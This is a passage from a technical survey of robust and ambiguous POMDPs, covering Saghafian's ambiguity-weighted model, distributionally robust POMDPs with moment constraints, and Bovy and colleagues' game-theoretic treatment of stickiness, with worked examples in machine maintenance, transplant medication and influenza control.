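The value function of an ambiguous POMDP need not be convex. Saghafian gives an example with three levels of unemployment, three inflation targets and three models, in which the value function is not convex when α is 0.95. The non-convexity comes from the worst-case minimum, since the best-case term is a maximum of convex functions and is therefore convex. Osogami's minimax argument does not apply, because it needs convex uncertainty sets and a finite list of models is not convex.

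Saghafian proves that the value function is piecewise linear and convex at every finite horizon if, for each action at each step, the same model is worst for all beliefs. The agent can then use alpha-vectors much as in an ordinary POMDP.

Saghafian finds sets with this property by comparing how informative the models are. One model is less informative than another if its observations are a garbled version of the other's, with noise that does not depend on the state. For example, reversing a quarter of the best alarm's readings gives an alarm that goes off with probability 0.7 for a worn machine and 0.3 for a sound one. This is the worst alarm in the set, and it is a garbled version of every other one. According to Saghafian, a model that is less informative than all the others is always the worst.

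This works for the alarm because inspecting a machine does not change its condition, whichever model is true. It can fail if the models disagree about the transitions. For example, in one model some action might always leave the machine sound, so the observation afterwards reveals nothing about its earlier condition. Under the formal definition, this model is less informative than any other, but it may well be the best for the agent.

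### Control limits for machine replacement

A control-limit policy replaces a machine once the evidence of wear passes a threshold. Such policies are easy to follow, and a planner who knows that one of them is optimal only has to find the threshold. An earlier manuscript of the same work, Saghafian's *Ambiguous Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015), extends the known results for ordinary POMDPs to the ambiguous case. The theorem has four main conditions:

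- The agent has only two actions, to replace the machine or to keep running it.
- Replacement puts the machine into a known condition, which may depend on the model.
- Under every model, a running machine in better condition is more likely to stay in good condition and to give good readings. (The precise requirement concerns ratios of probabilities.)
- Rewards rise with the machine's condition, and so does the advantage of running it over replacing it.

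Then for every α, the optimal policy switches from replacing the machine to running it as the belief shifts towards better conditions. With two conditions, the threshold for switching is a single number. With three, it is a curve in the triangle of beliefs, which Saghafian approximates by a straight line. In an example with three models and α = 0.4, the best line is close to the true curve. If one model is worst for all beliefs, the set of beliefs at which the agent should replace the machine is also convex.

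The restriction to two actions excludes the maintenance example, which has inspection as a third action. Ross showed in 1971 that even in an ordinary POMDP with two states, the optimal policy may not have a control limit.

### Medication after a kidney transplant

The most detailed application is treatment after a kidney transplant. Patients take drugs such as tacrolimus to prevent organ rejection, but high doses can cause diabetes. Boloori, Saghafian and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Management of Post-transplant Medications*, modelled the choice of treatment using records of 407 patients who received a kidney at one hospital between 1999 and 2006.

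The physician makes 12 monthly decisions, each time choosing a low, medium or high dose of tacrolimus, with or without insulin. Nine of the 11 states combine a low, medium or high level of the drug in the blood with diabetes, prediabetes or neither. The other two are death and organ rejection. The physician observes these two directly but must infer the other nine from error-prone blood tests. The reward is quality-adjusted life expectancy, in which a year in poor health counts for less than a year in good health. The set of models reflects the errors in estimating the probabilities from the records.

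Boloori and colleagues report that over the first year the optimal policies improve quality-adjusted life expectancy by up to 4.58% and reduce medical spending by up to 11.57% compared with current practice, depending on the patient's risk factors. Part of the gain comes from allowing for ambiguity. Using an ordinary POMDP with a single estimated model instead would reduce a patient's quality-adjusted life expectancy by 1.04 to 4.68 weeks and add $31 to $214 to spending. More caution means more medication for non-white patients aged 50 or over with no history of diabetes and low-risk blood values, but not for some younger men with diabetes and high blood pressure.

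All these figures come from a numerical study. No patients were treated using these policies, so the gains depend on how well the fitted models describe the disease. Boloori and colleagues also say it is relatively restrictive to require that one model be worst for all beliefs. When no model in the set meets this condition, they suggest adding one that does, which makes the problem easier to solve but can make the policy more cautious than the data require. Saghafian's later paper, *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023), addresses learning treatment rules from observational data.

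### How much caution to choose

Saghafian objects to planning only for the worst case because it typically leads to overly conservative decisions. He also cites behavioural evidence, such as a survey in which entrepreneurs showed very little aversion to ambiguity. That evidence describes how people choose, but it gives a physician or an engineer little reason to choose the same way.

A numerical experiment in the 2015 manuscript addresses the question more directly, using the three models of the unemployment example and 231 starting beliefs spread evenly over the triangle. For each α, Saghafian computed the average reward the resulting policy loses compared with an agent that knows the true model. Values of α between 0.6 and 0.9 did better than either extreme, and 0.7 did best. The exact value mattered little near 0.7, and he proves that a sufficiently small change in α leaves the optimal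 policy the same.

But the experiment treats the three models as equally likely. A worst-case policy maximizes the lowest result rather than the average, so a compromise is expected to have the better average. And if the agent treats the models as equally likely, it doesn't need α. As Saghafian notes, it can make the unknown model part of the hidden state and solve an ordinary POMDP, which also lets it learn from the observations.

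Choosing α below 1 gives up the guarantee, because the computed value then includes some of the best case and the agent may earn much less. Saghafian instead gives an upper bound on the reward lost by not knowing the true model. The bound shrinks to zero as the models get closer together, but it is very loose. With two states, two observations, γ = 0.9 and a long horizon, it is 22,680εg, where g is the largest one-step reward in absolute value and ε is the largest difference between the models in the joint probability of a next state and an observation. No policy can lose more than 20g, so the bound is useful only if ε is below about 0.0009.

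The data do not determine α either, but they do help determine the size of the uncertainty set. When a worst-case policy seems too conservative, it is therefore better to check whether the set is too large before changing α. An intermediate α makes more sense when the set comes from a disagreement between experts that no available data can settle, and when a poor result would be tolerable.

### One fixed model, chosen anew at every step

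The ambiguous POMDP has a further difficulty that no choice of α removes. Saghafian assumes one true model, unknown to the agent, so the uncertainty is static. But the Bellman equation picks the worst and best models anew at every step, for each belief and action, which he compares to rectangularity. He also says that the aim is not to reduce the ambiguity by learning, yet the equation evaluates each model at the belief the agent would hold if it knew that model to be true.

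Suppose an alarm is correct with probability 0.9, unless its wires are crossed, in which case it is wrong with probability 0.9. The alarm is equally useful either way to someone who knows the wiring. The worst and best cases therefore coincide, and at even odds the equation gives the inspection plan a value of 3 for every α. But a single reading is useless to an agent that does not know the wiring. The most that agent can guarantee is 0, by not inspecting. An agent that kept a set of beliefs would notice the problem, because after one alarm the set would contain both 0.9 and 0.1.

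If the wiring is fixed, the agent could learn about it by testing the alarm several times on a machine it has just repaired. The Bellman equation assigns no value to such a test because it treats the wiring as known whenever the agent interprets a reading, and as free to change before the next one.

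## The distributionally robust POMDP with moment constraints

In their 2021 paper in the *SIAM Journal on Optimization*, Nakao and colleagues state two assumptions that are only implicit in Saghafian's equation: the transition and observation probabilities vary from period to period, and the agent learns their values at the end of each period. In their model, nature picks a distribution that generates these probabilities rather than picking the probabilities directly.

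### Probabilities and distributions over probabilities

A robust model treats all members of its uncertainty set alike and optimizes for the worst one. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain that this can be too conservative in practice, which led researchers to treat the unknown quantities as random and optimize for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. They credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

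Suppose that the alarm in the maintenance example is affected by temperature, so the probability that it sounds for a worn machine varies from day to day between 0.7 and 0.9. This interval is an uncertainty set. If the probability's average distance from 0.8 is also known to be at most 0.05, the ambiguity set contains every distribution over the interval that satisfies this constraint. A robust agent prepares for an alarm that sounds with probability 0.7 every day. The ambiguity set excludes this case, because the average distance from 0.8 would be 0.1. Constraints on averages, like this one, are called moment constraints.

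### One period of the model

Each period in the model of Nakao and colleagues has five steps:

1. The agent, whose belief is b, chooses an action a.
2. Nature, which knows b and a, picks a distribution μ from the ambiguity set for that action.
3. The distribution μ generates the probabilities p(s′,o | s,a) for every state s.
4. The state changes and produces an observation o according to p.
5. The agent learns both o and p.

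The ambiguity set is (s,a)-rectangular. In the version that the paper works out in detail, it contains the distributions for which

E |p(s′,o | s,a) − p̄(s′,o | s,a)| ≤ c(s′,o | s,a) for every s′ and o,

where p̄ is the nominal model and c limits the average deviation from it. To make this constraint linear, the authors add an auxiliary variable u that is always at least |p − p̄| and has mean c. Nakao, Jiang and Shen, in *Supplementary Materials*, the appendix to their article, allow any linear constraints on the means of p, u and the rewards. The possible values of these quantities must form a convex set, which conic constraints describe. (Conic constraints include linear inequalities and some curved ones, such as ellipsoids.)

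The Bellman equation is

Vₜ(b) = maxₐ min over μ of E [ Σₛ b(s) ( r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′,ₒ p(s′,o | s,a) Vₜ₊₁(b′) ) ],

where the expectation is over p drawn from μ, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives under the realised p. Because the agent learns p, it has only one belief to track and doesn't need the set of belief-and-reward pairs that Rasouli and Saghafian use. Nor does it need to randomise, since it learns p and nature sees its action anyway.

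The supplement also covers a variant in which the constraints link different actions and nature commits to μ before seeing the agent's action. Randomising can then help the agent, and the value function is still convex.

### Can the agent really learn the probabilities?

Nakao and colleagues admit that the fifth step is rather restrictive. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent needs p(s′,o | s,a) for every state s, including those the system was not in. It cannot learn all these probabilities from a single observed outcome, so it has to infer them from side information. Nakao and colleagues argue that this is possible when the probabilities depend in a known way on outside factors that the agent can measure after acting. Their example is electric power systems, which engineers can simulate reliably once they know the wind and solar radiation.

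The main application is influenza surveillance. The hidden state is the level of the epidemic, and the observation is the rate at which people visit doctors with influenza-like symptoms. A health authority chooses its restrictions and can then use data on humidity, travel and the evolution of the virus to infer the probabilities that applied. This inference is plausible for the spread of the disease, but the formula linking these factors to the probabilities is estimated from past data, and the authority doesn't observe its errors. The factors are also weak predictors of how readily sick people visit a doctor, which affects the observation probabilities.

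The prostate cancer example is weaker. Doctors monitor the disease with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), whose accuracy depends on the patient's condition. The authors suggest that the doctor can infer the true probabilities from the PSA result after each treatment. But the PSA result is the observation. A low reading may mean that the treatment worked or that the test missed the cancer, and the doctor cannot also use that reading to determine how accurate the test was.

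In the seasonal inventory example, a firm decides how much to produce without knowing the market trend, then observes demand, temperature and rainfall. The firm can measure the weather independently of demand, so the assumption is more reasonable here than in the cancer example. It still fails if much of the uncertainty comes from something other than the weather, such as competitors' prices.

### Why the value function is convex

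The proof extends Osogami's. If Vₜ₊₁ is the maximum over a set Λ of alpha-vectors, the expected result of action a at belief b under fixed probabilities p is

g(p) = Σₛ b(s) r(s,a) + γ Σₒ max over α in Λ of Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ p(s′,o | s,a) α(s′).

Nature minimises the mean of g(p) over all distributions in the ambiguity set. This is a linear program with infinitely many variables, because μ can put weight on any p. Its dual looks for the highest function of the form ω + ρ·u that never exceeds g(p) for any possible p and u. To check such a function, one has to minimise g(p) − ρ·u. The same minimax step as in Osogami's proof and further applications of duality then remove ω, ρ and u, which leaves

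Vₜ(b) = maxₐ max over αₒ in the convex hull of Λ of Σₛ b(s) [ r(s,a) + γ min over p in B(s,a) of Σₛ′,ₒ p(s′,o) αₒ(s′) ].

Here B(s,a) is an interval set containing every joint distribution p with |p(s′,o) − p̄(s′,o | s,a)| ≤ c(s′,o | s,a) for all s′ and o. Vₜ is therefore again a maximum of linear functions of b. The paper also proves that value iteration converges over an infinite horizon if γ is below 1.

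Nakao and colleagues call the value function piecewise linear and convex, but their theorem proves only convexity, because it allows infinitely many linear functions. With a finite horizon, the number of linear pieces is finite for the average-deviation set, because B(s,a) is a polytope, but may be infinite for the general set in the supplement.

### Nature gains nothing by varying the probabilities

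The final equation no longer contains the distribution μ and is Osogami's robust backup for the interval set B(s,a). Nakao and colleagues mention, while describing their algorithm, that the worst distribution is a point mass, so it always generates the same p. They don't conclude that the whole model is equivalent to a robust POMDP. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, shows this equivalence and the condition it depends on.

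The function g is a sum of maxima of linear functions of p, so it is convex in p. Jensen's inequality then gives

E [g(p)] ≥ g(E [p]).

If nature replaces μ with a point mass at the mean of μ, the agent's expected result stays the same or falls. So if the ambiguity set contains a point mass at every attainable mean, nature can restrict itself to point masses. Choosing a point mass is the same as choosing p itself, so the problem becomes a robust POMDP whose uncertainty set is the set of attainable means.

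Variation in p helps the agent because the agent learns p before it acts again. Suppose a type A pump has a nominal probability of 0.7 of leaking on the left, with an average deviation of at most 0.1. Nature could set the probability to 0.7 in three restarts out of four and to 0.3 in the fourth, which gives an average deviation of 0.1 and a mean of 0.6. The agent opens the left side when the probability is 0.7 and the right side when it is 0.3, so it earns 0.7 on average. If nature always sets the probability to 0.6, the agent earns only 0.6.

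The average-deviation set meets the condition. The mean of p can't be farther from p̄ than p is on average, so every attainable mean lies in B(s,a). Conversely, a point mass at any member of B(s,a) satisfies the constraints if u always equals c. The model therefore has the same value function as Osogami's model with B(s,a) as its uncertainty set.

Although p̄ is called the mean, the constraints do not require the mean of p to equal p̄. If they did, p̄ would be the only attainable mean, and the problem would reduce to the nominal POMDP however large c was.

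The general set in the supplement also meets the condition. Its constraints on averages are linear, and its support (the set of values that p, u and the rewards can take) is closed and convex, so the mean of any allowed distribution is in the support. Even a constraint on the variance doesn't force p to vary. It requires u to be at least (p − p̄)² and to have a given mean, which only puts an upper bound on the variance.

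In the alarm example, suppose that the average deviation is at most 0.05 for both worn and sound machines. The equivalent uncertainty set has intervals of 0.75 to 0.85 and 0.15 to 0.25, and the inspection plan guarantees −3.5 for a worn machine and 6.5 for a sound one:

| Model of the alarm | Inspect when the belief in "worn" is |
|---|---|
| Nominal | between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Distributionally robust, average deviation 0.05 | between 0.35 and 0.65 |
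| Robust, deviation up to 0.1 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |

The extra level is thus a reason to use a smaller uncertainty set when the probabilities vary and the goal is high average reward. It is less useful when the probabilities are fixed but poorly estimated. If the estimation errors are normally distributed, an interval of one mean absolute deviation either side of the estimate contains the true value only about 58% of the time.

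### Constraints that force the probabilities to vary

Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, study the fully observed case and allow bounds on the probability that the parameters fall in a given region, which the model of Nakao and colleagues leaves out. If p must fall in one region with probability at least 40% and in a separate region with probability at least 40%, no point mass satisfies both constraints. Yu and Xu recommend separate regions for data with several peaks.

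In an MDP, moment constraints still lead to an ordinary robust problem. Yu and Xu use the fact that a policy's expected reward depends only on the mean of the parameters if the parameters are independent across states and redrawn at each visit. The value of each next state doesn't depend on p, so g is linear and variation in p has no effect. The same is true with a hidden state if p is redrawn each period and the agent never learns it, because the probability of each next state and observation is then the mean of p.

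When the agent learns p, forced variation can make a large difference. If the pump's probability of a left-hand leak must be 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half, the only attainable mean is 0.5. A robust POMDP over the attainable means would then have a value of only 0.5, although the agent can earn 0.8.

This matters for the applications that Nakao and colleagues have in mind, because the weather and the spread of influenza do vary. Kuhn and colleagues point out that moment constraints always admit some implausible distributions that enough data would rule out. A point mass is one example, since two different recorded values of p show that p varies. Ambiguity sets that stay close to the recorded data, such as a small enough Wasserstein ball, can exclude point masses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) combines the two kinds of information in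 fully observed problems.

### Searching between two bounds

Nakao and colleagues compute policies by adapting heuristic search value iteration, which Osogami also used. The aim is to close the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the value at the starting belief.

The lower bound is a set of alpha-vectors. It starts with one vector, based on repeating a single action forever and always receiving that action's worst reward. The upper bound is a list of beliefs with a value for each, and the algorithm interpolates between these values. The first entries are the beliefs that put all probability on one state. Their values come from a fully observed MDP in which nature picks the best distribution for the agent instead of the worst.

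Each round then follows one path into the future:

- For every action, the algorithm finds nature's worst distribution according to the lower bound. It follows the action with the highest upper bound, so an action that only looks good has its upper bound corrected.
- It follows the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap, computes the new belief and repeats the process there.
- It stops at depth t once the gap is at most ε/γᵗ, where ε is the tolerance at the start. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.95, a gap of 2.8 is acceptable 20 steps ahead.
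- On the way back, it solves linear programs to improve both bounds at every belief it visited.

The lower-bound update mixes alpha-vectors using the weights from the linear program. This avoids the overestimate in Osogami's published backup at every state that has positive probability under the current belief. A state with zero probability contributes nothing to the objective, so the linear program may return any allowed p for it, and the new vector can then be too high in that state. Minimising separately for each state, with the mixed vectors fixed, would correct this.

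Smith and Simmons proved that the original algorithm for ordinary POMDPs terminates, because it needs to consider only finitely many futures to reach a given tolerance. In the distributionally robust version, nature has a continuum of choices, and the distributionally robust paper shows convergence only numerically.

### The influenza experiments

The main test problem has two hidden states, epidemic and no epidemic. The agent can impose one of three levels of restrictions, or impose none and pay for an inspection that gives better information about the spread of the disease.

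| Reward per period | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | −100 | −50 | −25 | −110 |
| No epidemic | 0 | −20 | −40 | −20 |

At Level 0, an epidemic continues with probability 0.99 and a new one starts with probability 0.3. Each further level reduces both probabilities by 0.1. The agent observes the rate of patients with symptoms, divided into five bands. During an epidemic, an inspection gives a reading in the highest band with probability 0.89. With a discount factor of 0.95, repeating Level 2 at its worst reward of −40 gives an initial lower bound of −800 at every belief.

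To compare policies, Nakao and colleagues generated ten random values for the probability that an epidemic continues at Level 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around 0.79. (They describe it as the probability that the epidemic ends, which does not match their transition matrix.) The nominal policy used the average of the ten values. The distributionally robust policy also used their average absolute deviation. The robust policy used an L1 ball around the average, with the largest L1 distance of any sample as its radius. The authors then simulated each policy 5,000 times in three environments. The first number in each cell is the median reward and the second is the 5th percentile:

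| Policy | Nominal environment | Distributionally robust environment | Robust environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | −541 / −657 | −610 / −696 | −597 / −711 |
| Distributionally robust | −559 / −669 | −590 / −678 | −594 / −706 |
| Robust | −570 / −689 | −586 / −692 | −598 / −699 |

At the 5th percentile, each policy does best in the environment it was designed for. In the nominal environment, the distributionally robust policy's median is 18 points below the nominal policy's, and the robust policy's is 29 below. According to the paper, the robust policy also does worse than the distributionally robust policy on both measures in the distributionally robust environment. The reported figures show this at the 5th percentile, but the robust policy's median of −586 is better than the distributionally robust policy's −590. This doesn't contradict the theory, since the policies maximise worst-case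 expected reward rather than the median.

Because the distributionally robust model reduces to a robust POMDP, both cautious policies in the comparison solve robust POMDPs and differ only in their uncertainty sets. If both sets constrain the joint probabilities, as the model does, the interval set lies inside the L1 ball. The intervals allow a total deviation of at most the samples' average L1 distance, and the ball's radius is the largest of those distances. For ten normally distributed values, the largest deviation is typically a little over twice the average. The experiment therefore shows that a smaller uncertainty set gives a less cautious policy. A robust POMDP with the same intervals would have the same optimal policies as the distributionally robust model.

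In further tests, only the probabilities for Level 0 during an epidemic were uncertain, and c was 0.03, 0.06 or 0.09 for every joint outcome. As c increased, the agent switched from Level 0 to inspection at a lower believed probability of an epidemic. When that probability was high, it chose Level 1 or Level 2 whether or not it allowed for the uncertainty. When c was 0.05 and the number of uncertain state-action pairs rose from two to five, each added pair lowered the value. Once the probabilities for Level 1 were uncertain, Level 1 was optimal over a narrower range of beliefs.

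The paper also tests policies designed for one value of c against a nature that uses another, from 0 to 0.09. It reports that the reward was not sensitive to the mismatch.

### Adding noise to the revealed probabilities

Nakao and colleagues also tested what happens if the agent learns p only approximately. They added normal noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.3, to the revealed probability that an epidemic continues at Level 0, and redrew any value outside the range from 0 to 1. The mean reward, its standard deviation and its 5th and 95th percentiles all stayed within 2.5% of their noise-free values. They conclude that the assumption that the agent learns p is relatively weak.

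The test is too mild to support this conclusion. It changes a single probability, which affects the belief only after the agent chooses Level 0, which it does when it thinks an epidemic is unlikely. Suppose it assigns an epidemic a probability of 0.1. With the true value of 0.99, the predicted chance of an epidemic in the next period is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.37. At the highest noise level, the agent learns a value of about 0.76 on average, which lowers the prediction only to about 0.35. Errors in the probability that a new epidemic starts, or in the accuracy of an inspection, would be a harder test.

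### Larger epidemics and run times

The larger test problems come from the SIR model of epidemics, which tracks the shares of the population that are susceptible, infected and recovered. The agent has four actions, each combining strict or loose limits on contact with cheap or expensive testing. The problems have 4, 8 or 16 states and three possible observations. In the first series of experiments, the probabilities were uncertain only under loose limits, with c = 0.02.

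The ordinary POMDP took about 150 seconds to solve with 4 or 8 states, but only 14 seconds with 16. Nakao and colleagues report that the distributionally robust version took longer as the numbers of states and ambiguity sets grew. In a second series, they kept 8 states and varied the number of actions with uncertain probabilities:

| Uncertain actions | Run time in seconds | Value at the starting belief |
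|---|---|---|
| 1 | 614 | −62.64 |
| 2 | 625 | −64.58 |
| 3 | 1,012 | −71.71 |
| 4 | 1,497 | −72.99 |

The paper gives the corresponding numbers of ambiguity sets as 8, 16, 32 and 64, but with 8 states they should be 8, 16, 24 and 32. Run time therefore rose by a factor of about 2.4 as the number of sets quadrupled. The experiments ran in Python on an Intel Core i5 computer, so a faster implementation could probably handle somewhat larger problems. Since the average-deviation set reduces to intervals, these run times also indicate how long it takes to solve Osogami's robust POMDP at this scale.

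## Robust POMDPs as games with hidden information

The models so far differ in whether nature must keep one set of probabilities or may change them at every step, and in whether it chooses before or after it sees the agent's current action. Bovy and colleagues make both assumptions explicit parts of the problem and prove that changing either one can change the robust value. They also translate every robust POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), a game with random transitions in which the players see only observations of the state.

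### When nature's choices become fixed

In their framework, the unknown probabilities depend on a list of variables. The uncertain alarm has two variables, the probability p that it sounds when the machine is worn and the probability q that it sounds when the machine is not. At every step, nature gives each variable a value allowed by the uncertainty set. A stickiness function determines which values nature must keep from then on. For each variable, it returns 1 (keep) or 0 (free to change), depending on what nature currently observes and on the agent's action.

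Bovy and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that has to reach its destination using only estimates of its location. If a dented blade makes the drone drift, the probability of drifting is unknown but constant, so nature's first choice sticks for the whole flight. This is full stickiness, or static uncertainty. If the wind causes the drift, the probability can change from one moment to the next, so none of nature's choices stick. This is zero stickiness, or dynamic uncertainty.

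Partial stickiness lies between these extremes. Suppose a municipality creates no-fly zones and plans to install monitors in them. It tries out several placements first, so the probability of detecting the drone can vary. Once it has observed a drone in a zone, it makes the placement final, and the probability is then fixed.

### Who moves first

Nature always sees the agent's earlier actions, but it sees the current action before choosing only if the agent moves first. Simultaneous moves are equivalent to nature moving first, because the agent never directly sees what nature chose.

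A single decision shows the effect. Action a earns 300 with probability p, action b earns 300 with probability 1 − p, and nature can set p anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If the agent moves first, nature answers a with p = 0.1 and b with p = 0.9, so the agent expects 30 either way. If nature moves first, its best choice is p = 0.5, and the agent can guarantee an expected 150 by tossing a coin.

The difference in this example arises because the same p governs both actions. Hidden information plays no part, since the state is fully visible. Bovy and colleagues call the model non-rectangular, although it would satisfy the weaker condition of s-rectangularity because p matters in only one state.

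With an (s,a)-rectangular set and zero stickiness, the order of moves makes no difference even if the state is hidden, for the same reason as in a robust MDP. With full stickiness, the order can matter, because a nature that moves second sees the agent's first action before it fixes the probabilities for the entire run. An appendix to the 2024 paper contains a fully sticky model in which the order changes the value even though the uncertainty set is a-rectangular, meaning that nature's choices for different actions are independent but its choices for different states may be linked.

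### What the game keeps track of

The translation splits each step of the robust POMDP into two turns. When the agent moves first, they work as follows:

1. The game is in an agent state, which consists of the true state s and a list f of the variable values that have already stuck. At the start, f is empty.
2. The agent chooses an action a and receives the reward r(s,a). The game moves to a nature state, which consists of s, f and a.
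3. Nature chooses values for all the variables. They have to agree with f.
4. These values determine the transition probabilities, and the game draws the next state s′ from them. It adds any newly stuck values to f.

Each player sees a private observation of the state and a shared public observation. Nature also sees the agent's action and remembers its own choices. The agent sees neither nature's choices nor the list f. Nature may not see the true state either, but this limits it little, because it chooses values for every state the system could be in.

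If we delete nature's turns from a play of the game, we get one run of the robust POMDP with the same rewards. Each player has the same information at corresponding moments in the two models, so every policy in one model has exactly one counterpart in the other. Bovy and colleagues prove that corresponding pairs of policies have the same expected reward. An optimal policy for the game is therefore optimal for the robust POMDP, so we can also use methods for solving such games to solve robust POMDPs.

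The list f makes the games for static and dynamic uncertainty very different. Under zero stickiness, f stays empty, so a problem with n states and k actions produces a game with n + nk states. Nature has infinitely many options at each turn, but they all lead to the same few states. Under full stickiness, nature makes only one real choice, but each option leads to its own copy of the rest of the game, so the game has infinitely many states.

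### The same alarm, heard twice

Static and dynamic uncertainty give the same value in an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP because neither player gains from memory. But an agent that cannot see the state needs memory, and nature may then gain from remembering the same observations.

The first sign of this is in the beliefs. Suppose the maintenance engineer inspects the machine twice and gets an alarm followed by silence. If p₁ and p₂ are the alarm probabilities for a worn machine at the two inspections, and q₁ and q₂ those for a sound machine, the belief that the machine is worn is

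p₁(1 − p₂) / [ p₁(1 − p₂) + q₁(1 − q₂) ].

Under static uncertainty, p₁ = p₂ and q₁ = q₂. The product p(1 − p) is 0.21 at p = 0.7 and 0.09 at p = 0.9, and q(1 − q) covers the same range. The belief therefore lies between 0.09/0.30 = 0.3 and 0.21/0.30 = 0.7. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature can combine p₁ = 0.9 with p₂ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.1 with q₂ = 0.3, which gives a belief of 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. Swapping the two values in each pair gives a belief of about 0.21.

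The wider range of beliefs doesn't lower the robust value in this example. The alarm with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 is the least informative at every inspection, whatever the engineer has heard before, so nature would choose it each time even if it were free to switch. The static and dynamic values are therefore the same. They can differ only if nature's best choice depends on the past.

### What nature gains from memory

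Bovy and colleagues construct an (s,a)-rectangular model in which it does. The agent first receives one of two signals, red or blue, with probability 0.5 each. After red, the hidden state is X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. After blue, it is always Y. Nature then determines which action will pay:

| Hidden state | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | with probability p, only a pays, and it pays 200 | otherwise only b pays, and it pays 100 |
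| Y | with probability q, only b pays, and it pays 200 | otherwise only a pays, and it pays 100 |

Both p and q lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent sees neither the hidden state nor the outcome. It has to choose between a and b knowing only the signal, which nature also sees.

After red, the agent's best policy is to choose a with probability 1/3. This makes the result in state X the same for every p, and the expected reward is 63⅓ + 10q. A higher q benefits the agent because the agent usually chooses b, which yields a reward in state Y only with probability q.

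After blue, an agent that chooses a with probability 2/3 earns 66⅔ for every q. If it chooses a with probability 0.7 instead, it earns 70 − 10q. Under static uncertainty, 0.7 is the better choice because the same q applies after both signals, so the average of 63⅓ + 10q and 70 − 10q is 66⅔ whatever nature does. Nature's best reply is p = q = 1/3, which prevents the agent from earning more.

Under dynamic uncertainty, nature can choose q after seeing the signal. After red it sets q to 0.1, which reduces the agent's expected reward from 66⅔ to 64⅓. After blue it returns to q = 1/3, because q = 0.1 would let the agent earn 90 by choosing a. The robust value is the average of 64⅓ and 66⅔, which is 65½.

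Nature's memory therefore lowers the agent's value by 1⅙ here. If the agent could see the states and outcomes, it would always choose the rewarded action. Then p = q = 0.1 would be worst after either signal, and the value would be 110 with or without nature's memory. When the states are hidden, the agent's behaviour in Y depends on the signal it saw earlier, so the worst q does too.

Policies computed under the wrong assumption do worse. The following guarantees come from the paper's value functions:

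| Policy | Guarantee under static uncertainty | Guarantee under dynamic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Best for static uncertainty | 66⅔ | 62⅔ |
| Best for dynamic uncertainty | 65½ | 65½ |

The static policy relies on gains after one signal offsetting losses after the other. If nature can change q, it sets q to 0.1 after red and 0.9 after blue, so the agent loses after either signal.

### When nature has to randomise

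In that example nature does not need to randomise, because each variable affects a run at most once and the expected reward is linear in it. Randomising can make a difference when a variable affects a run twice. If q is either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability and then stays fixed, two independent events of probability q both occur with probability (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41. If q is always 0.5, they both occur with probability 0.25. Under static uncertainty, a random choice between two models is therefore different from their average, even if the average is in the uncertainty set.

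Bovy and colleagues extend the red and blue example in this way and let nature move first. Under full stickiness, nature's best policy picks one of three models at random at the start, choosing p = q = 0.1 with probability about 0.71. They also test observation-based stickiness, which fixes a variable as soon as nature's latest observation and the agent's action indicate that it might have affected a transition. In this example, nature can then wait for the signal before it commits.

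| Stickiness | Robust value |
|---|---|
| Full | 74.03 |
| Observation-based | 71.90 |
| Zero | 70.85 |

About two thirds of the drop from full to zero stickiness comes from letting nature see the signal before it commits, and the rest from letting it change its choice afterwards.

### Equilibrium over a finite horizon

Does every robust POMDP have an optimal value and an optimal policy? Osogami and Nakao and colleagues answered this for their own models, but their arguments don't cover arbitrary stickiness or uncertainty sets without rectangularity. Bovy and colleagues prove that for any finite horizon

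max over π of min over θ of V(π,θ) = min over θ of max over π of V(π,θ),

where θ is nature's policy and V(π,θ) is the expected total reward. (Strictly, the minimum may be a limit that nature can approach but not reach.) It follows that neither player gains by learning the other's complete policy in advance. This is a different matter from the order of play. In the single decision with a value of 30 or 150, each version has its own equilibrium, because nature's policies can use the agent's action in one version and not in the other.

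The usual equilibrium theorems require both players to have finitely many actions, but nature can choose from a continuum. The proof therefore treats the two players differently:

- It defines a statistic that keeps track of the possible histories and of nature's policy so far. This statistic becomes the state of a new game, which the players cannot observe, so they are in effect choosing complete plans.
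- It replaces policies that randomise at every step with policies that pick a deterministic plan at random before the start. Both kinds achieve the same results, because the players remember everything they have observed.
- With a finite horizon and finitely many observations and actions, the agent has only finitely many deterministic plans, although nature may have infinitely many. A 1986 theorem by López and Vercher on such semi-infinite games provides the equilibrium.

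A finite number of plans on one side is enough because, if the agent has finitely many plans, each policy of nature can be represented by a finite list of the expected rewards of those plans against it. When nature randomises over policies, the resulting list is a weighted average of the lists for those policies, so the lists that nature can achieve form a convex set. The probabilities that the agent can assign to its plans form a closed and bounded convex set. A minimax theorem then applies, and the agent has a policy that attains the value. Nature also has such a policy if its set of achievable lists is closed. For instance, if p can come arbitrarily close to 0.1 without reaching it, there may be no value of p that is worst for the agent.

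The equilibrium also helps check a solution. Any fixed policy for the agent gives a lower bound on the robust value, and any fixed policy for nature gives an upper bound. In the static version of the red and blue example, both bounds are 66⅔, so no further search is needed.

### Discounted rewards without a final step

Bovy and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. In a talk in May 2026, Suilen still listed game semantics for this case as an open problem. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) have since partly answered the question in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, for dynamic uncertainty and (s,a)-rectangular sets that are polytopes.

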